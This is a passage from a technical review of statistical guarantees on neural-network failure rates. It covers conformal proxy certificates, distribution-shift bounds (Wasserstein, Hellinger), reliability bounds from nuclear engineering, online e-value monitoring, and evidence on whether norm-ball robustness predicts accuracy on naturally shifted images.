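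Blohm and colleagues point to two possible causes of the failures, the natural variance of their checks and differences between the sampled and test images. Five of the six failures in the first row came from a single split of the data, and Blohm and colleagues report a similar pattern for ResNet20. Excluding both groups leaves 5 failures in 180 runs, or 2.8%, which they consider close to the 1% that δ allows. This count is generous because they chose which groups to exclude after seeing the results. But the checks are also noisy. At the highest thresholds, only about 130 of the 10,000 test images remain, so two counterexamples are enough to exceed a bound of 1%.

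A more serious problem is that the 989,534 images were not independent draws from anything like an operational profile. Blohm and colleagues made them by adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10's 10,000 validation images, so each photograph appears about 100 times. By the formula above, 10,000 independent images support only ε = 0.0072. With p_min = 0.01, the upper bound would be 72% instead of 1%.

The choice of oracle changes what the guarantee covers. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because it may miss a closer adversarial example. A guarantee based on PGD therefore limits how often PGD succeeds, and a better attack may succeed more often. The verifier can only understate the radius, so its errors make the guarantee more conservative. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly limits its guarantee to a named attack. It tests whether a model's failure rate under that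 attack is below α, with at most a ζ probability of wrongly declaring the model safe.

With either oracle, the guarantee covers stability but not correctness. A classifier that outputs "dog" for every input with full confidence would pass at every radius. The theorem holds for any two numbers assigned to each input, so an assessor with labelled data could set rob(x) to zero whenever the output is wrong. The guarantee would then cover correctness too, but a single confident mistake in the sample would reduce the guaranteed radius to zero at every confidence threshold up to that of the mistake. The bound from certified accuracy works better for imperfect models because it depends on the number of failures in the sample and does not require that number to be zero.

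### When the sample comes from a slightly different distribution

Blohm and colleagues also prove a version for samples that come from a distribution D′ other than the operational profile D. They measure the difference by the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. A quadrant with a probability below ε under D′ has a probability below ε + Λ under D, and the share of inputs that reach the confidence threshold can fall from p_min to p_min − Λ. The bound becomes

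(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ)

The effect of a small shift depends mainly on p_min:

| Λ | ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 | ε = 0.0025, p_min = 0.05 | ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 0.025% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 7.1% | 0.28% |
| 0.005 | no bound | 17% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | no bound | 31% | 2.6% |

With the attack settings in the first column, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to (0.0001 + 0.001)/(0.01 − 0.001), or about 12%. The bound passes 100% at a distance of about 0.005, and at 0.01 the denominator is zero. The bound rises this quickly because a shift of 0.5% could consist entirely of confident, fragile inputs, which would then make up half of a group that has only 1% of the probability. An assessor who expects any shift should make claims only about thresholds that a large share of inputs reach.

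The theorem gives no guarantee for the clean test images in the experiments. A program that measures pixel noise could probably tell nearly all of the noisy validation images from clean ones, so the total variation distance between the two is close to 1. But the argument only requires the distributions of robustness and confidence to be close, and the 211 consistent runs suggest that they often were. Total variation distance can be large even when each image has changed only slightly. Certificates based on transport distance instead measure how far the inputs have moved.

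### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues use a random sample to calibrate their proxy certificate, a substitute for randomised smoothing that needs less computation. Smoothing runs the model 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to certify it. The proxy replaces those 1,950 runs with one. It adds noise to the image once, runs the model, and accepts the image if the chosen label's score exceeds a threshold τ.

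A high score proves nothing, so the proxy will accept some images whose label an attacker has flipped. These are false approvals. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing τ so that their average rate is at most α:

1. Collect n unlabelled images like those expected in use, none of them from the training set, and run the full certificate on each.
2. For each possible τ, count the images that have no certificate but that the proxy accepts. Call this number k. Certified images don't count, because no attack within the radius can flip their labels.
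3. Choose the lowest τ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α′, where α′ is somewhat smaller than α.

Adding 1 counts the unseen next image as a false approval. The calculation assumes that this image is exchangeable with the other n, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 images are equally likely. It is then no more likely than any other to be a false approval, and its probability of being accepted without a certificate is at most α′.

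The gap between α′ and α allows for an attacker who also tries to raise the proxy's score. By the same mathematics as in randomised smoothing, moving an image by r can raise its probability of acceptance from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). This function is concave in p, so the same limit holds for averages, and the right choice is

α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

For α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, α′ is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the proxy may accept at most 12 that lack a certificate.

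Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network and α = 5%:

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing: certified | Correct and certified | Proxy: accepted | Correct and accepted | Accepted without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 72.9% | 56.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
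| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | none | none | – |

At radius 0.14, the proxy needs 51 model runs per image instead of 2,000, and it accepts four fifths as many images as smoothing certifies. At radius 0.75, α′ is so small that calibration would need about 1,200 images, but the experiments used at most 500, so the proxy accepts nothing. An operator can also run the full certificate on every image that the proxy rejects. This recovers all the certified images, but takes an average of 829 runs per image at radius 0.14 and 1,512 at 0.5.

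On CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, the method's average rate of false approvals was below 0.7% at every non-zero radius tested.

### One input or the average input

A smoothing certificate applies to the specific image the operator is looking at, while a proxy certificate limits the rate of false approvals only on average across inputs. That rate can be much higher for some kinds of input if it is low enough for others.

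Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the rate varies with the image's class and its proxy score. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6% of the accepted images lacked a full certificate, but the figure was 3.8% for ships and about 12% for cats and deer. Of the images scoring just above the threshold, 10% to 11% were accepted but lacked a certificate, compared with 0.1% of the tenth of images with the highest scores. An attacker who can choose the starting picture as well as how to alter it could keep submitting pictures from the weak groups. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the unaltered images follow the same distribution as the calibration set.

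The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while an operator has only one. In 500 repetitions with 500 calibration images each, at radius 0 and α = 5%, the measured rate averaged 5.0% with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The rate for any one threshold is therefore about as likely to exceed 5% as to stay below it. Conformal risk control allows 24 uncertified acceptances among 500 calibration images. Under the Clopper–Pearson formula, an operator who wanted 95% confidence in their own threshold could allow only 16.

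False approvals don't include the model's ordinary errors, so the operator has to add those to get a failure rate. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy accepts a wrong label on 7.6% of all images. Smoothing does no better, since a fifth of the images it certifies have the wrong label. If the model mislabels a share e of unaltered images, and the true label doesn't change within the ball, then the probability that an attacked image is both accepted and mislabelled is at most e + α. Estimating e requires labelled data, unlike calibrating the proxy.

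### Tower robustness

Tower robustness, a term used by Mu and Lim (2025) in *Get Global Guarantees*, does include correctness. It is the probability that the model correctly labels a random point from the norm ball around a labelled input, where that input is drawn at random from the distribution. The name comes from the tower law of probability, under which the average of the averages within each ball equals the overall average.

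One minus tower robustness is therefore a true failure rate for a profile in which random noise perturbs every input. If real inputs already contain all the noise they will ever have, this is the wrong profile, for the same reason that uniform cells gave such high failure rates for CIFAR-10.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness, because an image that is correctly classified and certified contributes exactly 1 to the average, and every other image contributes at least 0. The bound can be very loose, because a single adversarial example in the ball rules out a certificate but hardly affects tower robustness.

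Mu and Lim tighten it by testing random neighbours of each image. An exact binomial test at significance level a checks whether the share of wrong outputs in the ball is at most t. If a share P of the images pass, then

(1 − t)(P − a)/(1 + a) < tower robustness < 1 − t + tP/(1 − a)

For P = 0.95 and t = a = 0.01, this gives a range from 92.1% to 99.96%. With Mu and Lim's default of t = a = 0.1, the lower bound can't exceed 74% even if every image passes, so stricter tests are worth the extra computation.

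One study compared six training methods on 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, a method that trains for probabilistic robustness had the highest lower bound, over 90.6%, while ordinary adversarial training reached just over 80%. A network trained to be certifiable had one of the lowest bounds. Ranking models by certified accuracy can therefore nearly reverse their ranking by failures under random noise.

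A simpler way to estimate tower robustness, which needs neither t nor a, is to add random noise once to each of 10,000 labelled images and count the correct outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the share of correct outputs overstates tower robustness by more than 1.2 percentage points is at most 5%. This is ordinary testing on noisy inputs and involves no certificates.

### Sampling from a program

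All of these methods need independent inputs from the operational profile, and Blohm and colleagues had to expand 10,000 photographs into nearly a million. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead draws inputs from a probabilistic program, a generator that takes a class label, samples random values for a hierarchy of features, and produces an example of that class. The paper's program generates handwritten characters in 50 classes. It can produce any number of independent images, and each has a label because the program takes the label as input.

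For each generated image, Li and colleagues consider the share of points in the surrounding ball that violate a robustness requirement. Their cumulative robustness function R(t) is the probability that this share is at most t for a random image. The requirement can be that the model's output matches the true label, but in the main experiment they only required it to match the model's output on the unaltered image. The results therefore describe whether the output was stable, not whether it was correct, even though the labels were available.

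Multilevel splitting can estimate shares as small as 10⁻¹⁵, but it takes too long to run on every image, so Li and colleagues combine it with a faster estimate. For each image, they run the model on 200 random neighbours and record each neighbour's margin, the score difference that splitting also uses. The margin is positive when the neighbour violates the requirement. If the margins are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the share of violations is Φ(μ/s). They run splitting on a few images, use linear regression on a logarithmic scale to correct the normal estimate, and apply the correction to the rest.

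| Method | Images | R(10⁻⁵) (standard deviation) | R(10⁻¹⁰) | R(10⁻¹⁵) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7% (4.5) | – | – | 7,357 s |
| Splitting on every image | 70 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) | 7,262 s |
| Splitting on 60, regression for the rest | 800 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) | 6,878 s |

The standard deviations come from 30 repetitions, so they measure how much each estimate varies from one repetition to the next. They would not reveal an error that recurs every time, such as a normal curve that fits badly far into the tail.

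For failures under random noise, only the first column of results matters. The average share of violations is at most (1 − R(t)) + t, which is about 5% for t = 10⁻⁵. Using t = 10⁻¹⁵ raises this bound to 26.5%, although the additional images counted in 1 − R(t) have almost no violations. Those images matter only to an attacker who can search for the rare points where violations occur.

The remaining weakness is that R(t) describes characters the program generates, not ones people write. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is Λ, each value of R(t) could be lower by up to Λ for real handwriting. With Λ = 0.02, the 95.0% would support a claim of only 93.0%. Drawing more characters from the program makes the estimate of R(t) more precise, but the assessor needs real inputs to learn about Λ.

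## Does the claim survive when the inputs in use differ from the test data?

An operational failure rate is defined for one operational profile, and the profile changes when a hospital buys a new scanner or when winter comes. The bound from certified accuracy still holds if every input moves by up to the certified radius r, so it covers some distribution shift. In real shifts, though, a few inputs may change a lot while most hardly change. Several methods therefore bound the failure rate for every distribution within a given distance of the test distribution. The way they measure that distance determines which shifts they cover.

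### Moving probability

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose images differ only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 10. In testing, half of them have brightness 2 and half have 6. In use, half have 3 and half have 7. Moving every image up by 1 turns the first distribution into the second. Moving the 2s to 7 and the 6s to 3 would also work, but the average move would be 4. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, which is 1. In general,

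W(D, D′) = min E[d(X, X′)]

where X follows the test distribution D, X′ follows the distribution in use D′, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. In the methods below, each input keeps its correct label as it moves, so pairing inputs with different labels has infinite cost.

Ordinary certificates already give a bound for such shifts. Let q be the share of inputs that the model gets wrong or that have no certificate at radius r. If the average move is at most ε, then at most a share ε/r of inputs can move farther than r, since otherwise the average would exceed ε (this is Markov's inequality). The model gets every other input right, so

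failure rate in use ≤ q + ε/r

With q = 41% and an average move of one twentieth of r, the bound is 46%.

### One noisy copy

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, derive a bound that needs no certificate for any individual input. Their model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input once and outputs the network's label for that noisy copy, whereas Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many copies. The derivation has three steps:

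1. For two inputs a distance d apart, the total variation distance between their clouds of noisy copies is ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.
2. If both inputs have the same correct label, the network's chances of a correct output on them therefore differ by at most ψ(d).
3. Pair test inputs with inputs in use according to the cheapest plan. The two overall accuracies differ by at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs. Because ψ is concave, this average is at most ψ(ε), where ε is the average distance.

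The result is

accuracy in use ≥ accuracy in testing − ψ(ε)

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the model's accuracy falls by at most 8.0 percentage points. The bound also holds when an attacker chooses how far to move each image. For example, moving a tenth of the images by 1.0 and leaving the rest unchanged gives the same average distance of 0.1, and lowers accuracy by at most 6.8 points.

The operator only has to estimate the model's accuracy in testing. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples and a 99.9% Clopper–Pearson bound, and the estimate took about 25 seconds per model. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, has only 60,000 images, so the samples can't all be independent. The guarantee is for average accuracy and doesn't apply to any particular image, which may get different labels on different runs.

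The bound adds ψ(ε) to the failure rate, so it is of little use for very low rates. Even if the model never failed in testing, the bound would support a claim of one failure per million inputs only if inputs moved by at most 2.5 millionths of σ on average.

### Colour, hue and brightness

Pixel distance is a poor measure of many natural changes, because a slight tint alters every pixel. Kumar and colleagues instead measure the size of a colour shift by the numbers that define it. A colour shift has one number for each of the red, green and blue channels. It multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its number, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The size of the shift is the length of the vector of the three numbers, so doubling only the red channel is a shift of size 1. The model applies a random colour shift before classifying each image. The derivation still works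 because applying two colour shifts in a row is equivalent to applying a single one.

| Shift | Random change before classification | Largest possible loss of accuracy | Loss at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gaussian colour shift, σ = 10 | 2Φ(ε/20) − 1 | 4.0 points |
| Colour | Keep one random channel, set the others to zero | none | none |
| Hue | Rotate all hues by a random angle | none | none |
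| Brightness and saturation | Uniform shift between 0 and 12 | ε/12 | 8.3 points |

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue shifts and 87.1% for colour shifts with the one-channel method, both for shifts of any size. With the other two methods, certified accuracy fell as the shift grew.

Kumar and colleagues also tested two networks without the random step on randomly shifted images. One was an ordinary network, and the other was trained on randomly altered images. The certified accuracy was often higher than the ordinary network's measured accuracy. For small shifts, it was fairly close to the other network's measured accuracy, and for hue the two were almost equal. A worst-case shift could lower the measured accuracies further. *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trends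 for house numbers.

Randomly rotating the hue erases the original hue, so an image and its hue-shifted version give the network exactly the same distribution of inputs. With this kind of invariance, even a very low failure rate would stay the same after the shift. But the network can't use hue, which would rule out the method for recognising traffic lights. The certificate wouldn't apply there anyway, because changing red to green changes the correct label.

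### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train a network to do well on the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data. They typically use squared distance as the cost of a move. If ℓ(z) is the model's loss on input z, the worst average loss equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[φ(z₀)] }, where φ(z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² }

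We can imagine an attacker who may move any input z₀ but incurs a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance. Any choice of γ gives a valid upper bound.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and set γ = 1/r². To cause a failure on a correctly classified input with certified radius r, the attacker has to move it farther than r. The penalty for that move is more than 1, which exceeds the loss gained. The bound is then q + ρ/r², a squared version of the bound from Markov's inequality. If every input moves by a tenth of r, the shift adds 1 percentage point to the bound instead of 10.

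In training, Sinha and colleagues alter each example by gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty for moving the example, weighted by γ. They then adjust the network to lower its loss on the altered example. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the penalised loss has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the true maximum and the result is a certificate. A large γ corresponds to a small shift, so they promise only small to moderate robustness. For networks with ReLU units the maximisation is NP-hard, so they recommend smooth units. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

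The certificate bounds the average loss, which the assessor has to convert into a failure rate. With the common cross-entropy loss, a wrong output means the correct label had a probability of at most one half, so the loss was at least ln 2, or 0.69. A certified average loss of 0.2 therefore means the failure rate is at most 0.2/0.69, or 29%.

### When some inputs become more common

Suppose 10% of patients are ill in testing but 30% in use. The Wasserstein certificates don't cover this, because turning healthy cases into ill ones has infinite cost. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs and labels. If only the class frequencies change, from pᵢ to pᵢ′, then

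H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢ pᵢ′)

For the patients, H² = 1 − √(0.9 × 0.7) − √(0.1 × 0.3) = 0.033, so H is 0.18. Weber and colleagues' bound for a model with test failure rate e can be written as

failure rate in use ≤ sin²(arcsin √e + arccos(1 − H²))

as long as H² is at most 1 − √e. No bound based only on e and H can be tighter, because a distribution that makes all the errors more common by the same factor reaches it. The method needs no certificates and no access to the model's internals, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to large image and language classifiers.

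If e is 5%, the bound for the patients is 21.6%. This is pessimistic if only the class frequencies change. Even if all the errors were on ill patients, the model would fail on half of the ill patients, and its failure rate in use would be 15%. If the assessor knows that the model fails on 2% of healthy and 32% of ill patients, the failure rate in use is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 32% = 11%.

Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random class mixes for each of two datasets, and the measured error stayed well within the bounds. The bound was much closer to the measured error in an experiment with coloured digits, where colour indicated the correct class in the training set but the wrong class in the test set. A model that relies entirely on colour gets every training digit right and every test digit wrong. If 10% of inputs come from the test set and the rest from the training set, the model fails on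 10% of them, and the formula also gives exactly 10%.

Low failure rates are very sensitive to this kind of shift:

| Failure rate in testing | Bound at H = 0.01 | H = 0.05 | H = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| One in a million | 0.023% | 0.51% | 2.0% |

If the Hellinger distance H between the test inputs and the inputs in use is 0.01, a failure rate of one in a million in testing can become 229 in a million in use. The rate can rise this much because the shift could consist almost entirely of inputs that the model gets wrong, which were too rare in testing to matter.

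The Hellinger distance also ignores how far inputs move. In the brightness example, no value occurs both in testing and in use, so H reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is useless, although every image moved by only one step. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to both the Hellinger and total variation distances. Weber and colleagues found that Sinha and colleagues' certificate quickly became useless as the shift grew, and became looser for larger networks. But they used artificial data in overlapping Gaussian clouds, where the Hellinger distance works well.

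### Transferring test results to a new profile

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor after any of several kinds of incident. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand. That claim assumes each kind of incident is as common in use as in the tests.

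Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, drop this assumption. Suppose class i has had nᵢ tests without a failure, receives a share pᵢ of inputs in use, and has an unknown failure rate qᵢ. The probability of the clean record is at most e^(−Σ qᵢnᵢ), so at 95% confidence Σ qᵢnᵢ can't exceed ln 20, or about 3. The worst case for the overall rate, Σ pᵢqᵢ, puts all the failures in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share in use. The upper bound is therefore

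U ≈ 3 × max(pᵢ/nᵢ)

Take a camera system with 2,970 daytime tests and 30 night-time tests, all without a failure:

| Tests (day, night) | Share in use (day, night) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,970, 30 | 99%, 1% | 0.10% |
| 2,970, 30 | 80%, 20% | 2.0% |
| 2,970, 600 | 80%, 20% | 0.10% |

The 30 night tests can't rule out a 10% failure rate at night. Night inputs make up 20% of those in use, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 2% (1.9% by the exact calculation). This is twenty times the original bound because night inputs are twenty times as common in use as in the test data. Another 570 night tests without a failure, a 19% increase in the total number of tests, would restore the original bound.

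In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the rarest of five classes had 6 of 3,000 tests. When its share in use rose from 0.2% to 10.2%, the exact bound rose from 0.1% to 4.0%. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.2%, which is far too low. Engineers who don't know which class will become more common can keep the original bound by adding 300 tests to every class, which covers an increase of 10 percentage points in any of them.

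The classes can be any non-overlapping parts of the input space, including the cells used to estimate failure rates. If a class has no tests, every input in it could fail, which would add the class's whole share of inputs to the failure rate. The method also assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a failure rate measured at night in a city may not hold at night on an unlit road.

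Proofs that the model is right throughout a region carry over more easily to a new operational profile, because the new profile changes only the share of inputs that fall outside the proved regions.

### Can deployment data reveal the size of the shift?

All these bounds require some knowledge of the shift, which a log of unlabelled inputs doesn't always provide. Class shares are the easiest to estimate if something other than the model identifies the class, such as a photograph's timestamp. If the classes are the correct labels, as with the ill and healthy patients, someone has to diagnose a random sample of new cases.

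Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance between two general image distributions from data remains largely an open problem. A Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate from separate samples of images, because different photographs are usually far apart in pixel distance even when they come from the same profile. Under Kumar and colleagues' colour distance, two photographs are infinitely far apart unless one is an exact recolouring of the other.

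The experiments in the 2023 version of Kumar and colleagues' paper avoid the problem because the researchers made the shifts themselves. They either calculated the average shift in advance or measured it on pairs of original and altered images. An operator could collect similar pairs by photographing the same scenes with an old and a new camera, but ordinary logs don't contain such pairs.

Some shifts change what the correct output is. When a bank's rules change, a previously acceptable transaction may become suspicious even though the data look the same. The Wasserstein certificates don't cover such changes, and the failure rates from earlier tests no longer apply. New classes cause a similar problem, because a classifier can't output a label that isn't on its list.

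In theory, the Hellinger bound covers both cases, because it allows any change in inputs and labels. If 5% of inputs come to belong to a new class and nothing else changes, a model with a 5% failure rate will fail on 9.75% of inputs, and the bound on its failure rate is 19%. But the assessor has to know about the 5% to calculate this bound, and there may be no sign of it in the unlabelled inputs. The remedy is to keep labelling random samples of recent inputs, although each sample supports a claim only about the period it came from.

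### Rechecking during operation

An operator who computes an ordinary 95% bound every day and acts on the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) solves this problem for robots with a test that stays valid however often the operator checks the result.

Their robot has a safety filter that predicts how each action will change a safety score, which is based on obstacle clearance and braking distance. The filter allows only actions whose predicted score leaves a margin for error. An exceedance occurs when the real score falls short of the prediction by more than this margin. A larger margin is safer but slows the robot, so the aim is to find a small margin whose probability of exceedance is below a limit α.

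For each margin, the test tracks a measure of evidence that starts at 1. With α = 10%, one version multiplies it by 1.05 after a step without an exceedance and by 0.55 after an exceedance. If the true probability of an exceedance is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and if the probability is higher, the average factor is below 1. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The controller can therefore check it at every step and certify the margin as soon as it reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances. A fixed-length test would need only 29 steps without an exceedance, but those steps would have to be independent, whereas this test doesn't require independence or a constant profile.

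The certificate establishes only that the probability was below α at some moment before certification. In a simulation with stock prices, Trakas and colleagues' test certified one margin on day 725, and the probability later rose above α again. To use a certificate later, the controller needs a bound on how much the probability can have risen since that moment. The bound depends partly on how quickly the disturbances acting on the robot can change, which the designer has to know or estimate. The controller also starts new tests at regular intervals and divides the permitted 5% error among them. When no certificate is usable, it returns to a large margin that is assumed to be always safe.

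Trakas and colleagues simulated 200 runs through a maze for each of several settings, with a limit of 30% on the probability of an exceedance at any step. None of the runs with their controller broke the limit. Two existing adaptive methods broke it at some point in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs, although they aim only to keep the long-run average near 30%. At one setting, the most refined version finished the maze in an average of 51.3 seconds, versus 54.4 seconds with the large margin throughout.

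The robot detects each exceedance one step later, but the operator of an image classifier learns of an error only if someone labels the image, and often has no safe fallback. The same kind of test could instead monitor an event that can be detected without labels, such as an input falling outside all proved regions. For a very low limit, however, the test would take so long that the profile could change again before it finished.

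## Do norm balls contain the errors that occur in use?

If a model labels an image correctly, a certificate covers the ball around it, and the true label is the same throughout the ball, the ball contains no errors, so every error in use lies outside all such balls. A new photograph rarely lies within a certified radius of an old one, so certificates rule out errors on few of the inputs in use. An operator therefore needs to know whether models that are robust inside the balls also make fewer errors outside them. A certified ball can also contain errors, if the model mislabels the original image or if people read an altered version differently from the original.

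### Errors outside the ball

Research on norm balls grew out of concern about attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences that assume the same attacker, who receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found none. The attackers in their examples are not limited to small changes. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because viewers don't mind the cropping. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and the cars have to handle fallen signs anyway because the wind can also blow signs down.

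Even a change that nobody would notice can move an image outside the ball. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening each of them by one step out of 255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √150,528/255, or 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1 that Cohen and colleagues certified. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that, in d dimensions, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For this image and a radius of 1, that is about two thirds of one brightness step.

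An attacker may not need to alter an image to cause an error. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate is e, this takes 1/e attempts on average. Ladner and colleagues' certifiable CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 16.5% of unaltered test images, so the attack would take about six attempts. It would take 20 on an ordinary network with 95% accuracy.

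Gilmer and colleagues also tried two crude attacks on the best defended MNIST network of the time, trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Changing only the background, which left every digit legible, defeated the network completely. Drawing a random straight line across the digit produced an error after a median of six attempts.

One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, dissented from part of this argument. Goodfellow pointed out that a random test set is also a poor picture of use if attackers are present, and that an error which attackers can find and repeat easily matters more than its share of the input space suggests. The right choice of model then depends on the share π of inputs that come from attackers:

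failure rate = (1 − π) × error rate without attack + π × error rate under attack

Suppose an ordinary network fails on 5% of unaltered images and on every attacked one. Ladner and colleagues' certifiable network fails on 16.5% of unaltered images and on at most 34% of images attacked within its certified radius. It is guaranteed to have the lower failure rate only if attackers supply more than 15% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended network and one trained to resist attacks, in which the break-even share of attacked inputs was 7.1%. Few operators face that many attacks, and those who do can't assume that attackers will stay within the certified radius.

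### Robustness to altered images and accuracy on new ones

Certificates could still be useful indirectly, if whatever makes a model robust to small changes also makes it reliable on new photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by repeating the procedure behind the first. People do about equally well on both sets, but the models do worse on the new one.

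A model with higher accuracy on the old set nearly always has higher accuracy on the new set too, and this has to be separated from robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the old set)

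If models that score 80% on the old set typically score 70% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the old set and 72% on the new one has a ρ of 2 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness, ρ, in the same way for norm-bounded attacks and for artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog. Excluding the ordinary models, the correlation between ρ under attack and ρ on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. For corruptions it was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in ρ on ImageNetV2. Few models had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. Training on far more data helped most consistently, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

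The result was different for changes that resemble small perturbations. One test measured each model's accuracy on the frame it found hardest among about 20 neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models exceeded their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Their accuracy fell less from the central frame to the worst one, but it started lower, so on the worst frames they were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same network. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

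Later studies also find that adversarial and natural robustness can conflict. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between the two within each architecture. The conflict may not be inevitable, since *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) derives conditions under which training on adversarial perturbations improves robustness to distribution shift. These conditions depend on how easily the useful features separate the classes and how strongly a misleading feature correlates with the label.

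*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 current models that learn from both images and text. These included CLIP, which labels an image by matching it to captions, and versions of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned to resist small perturbations. The fine-tuned versions had accuracy comparable to standard CLIP's on ordinary ImageNet images but did worse on two sets of difficult photographs. They correctly labelled 34.17% of ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that a ResNet-50 network gets wrong, and 31.6% of a set showing objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with a sign reading "dog". SigLIP2, a newer model with a different training method, did best overall.

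These percentages are not failure rates in use, because the people who built the datasets chose or staged difficult images. Taori and colleagues found that, among ImageNet models better than a ResNet-50, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. If something similar holds for CLIP, a small loss of ordinary accuracy from the fine-tuning could explain much of the ImageNet-A gap.

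The strongest recent evidence for artificial tests comes from driving scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested models that mark the road, cars and pedestrians in a picture. It compared their scores on clear pictures that had been artificially corrupted with their scores on real pictures taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

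| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

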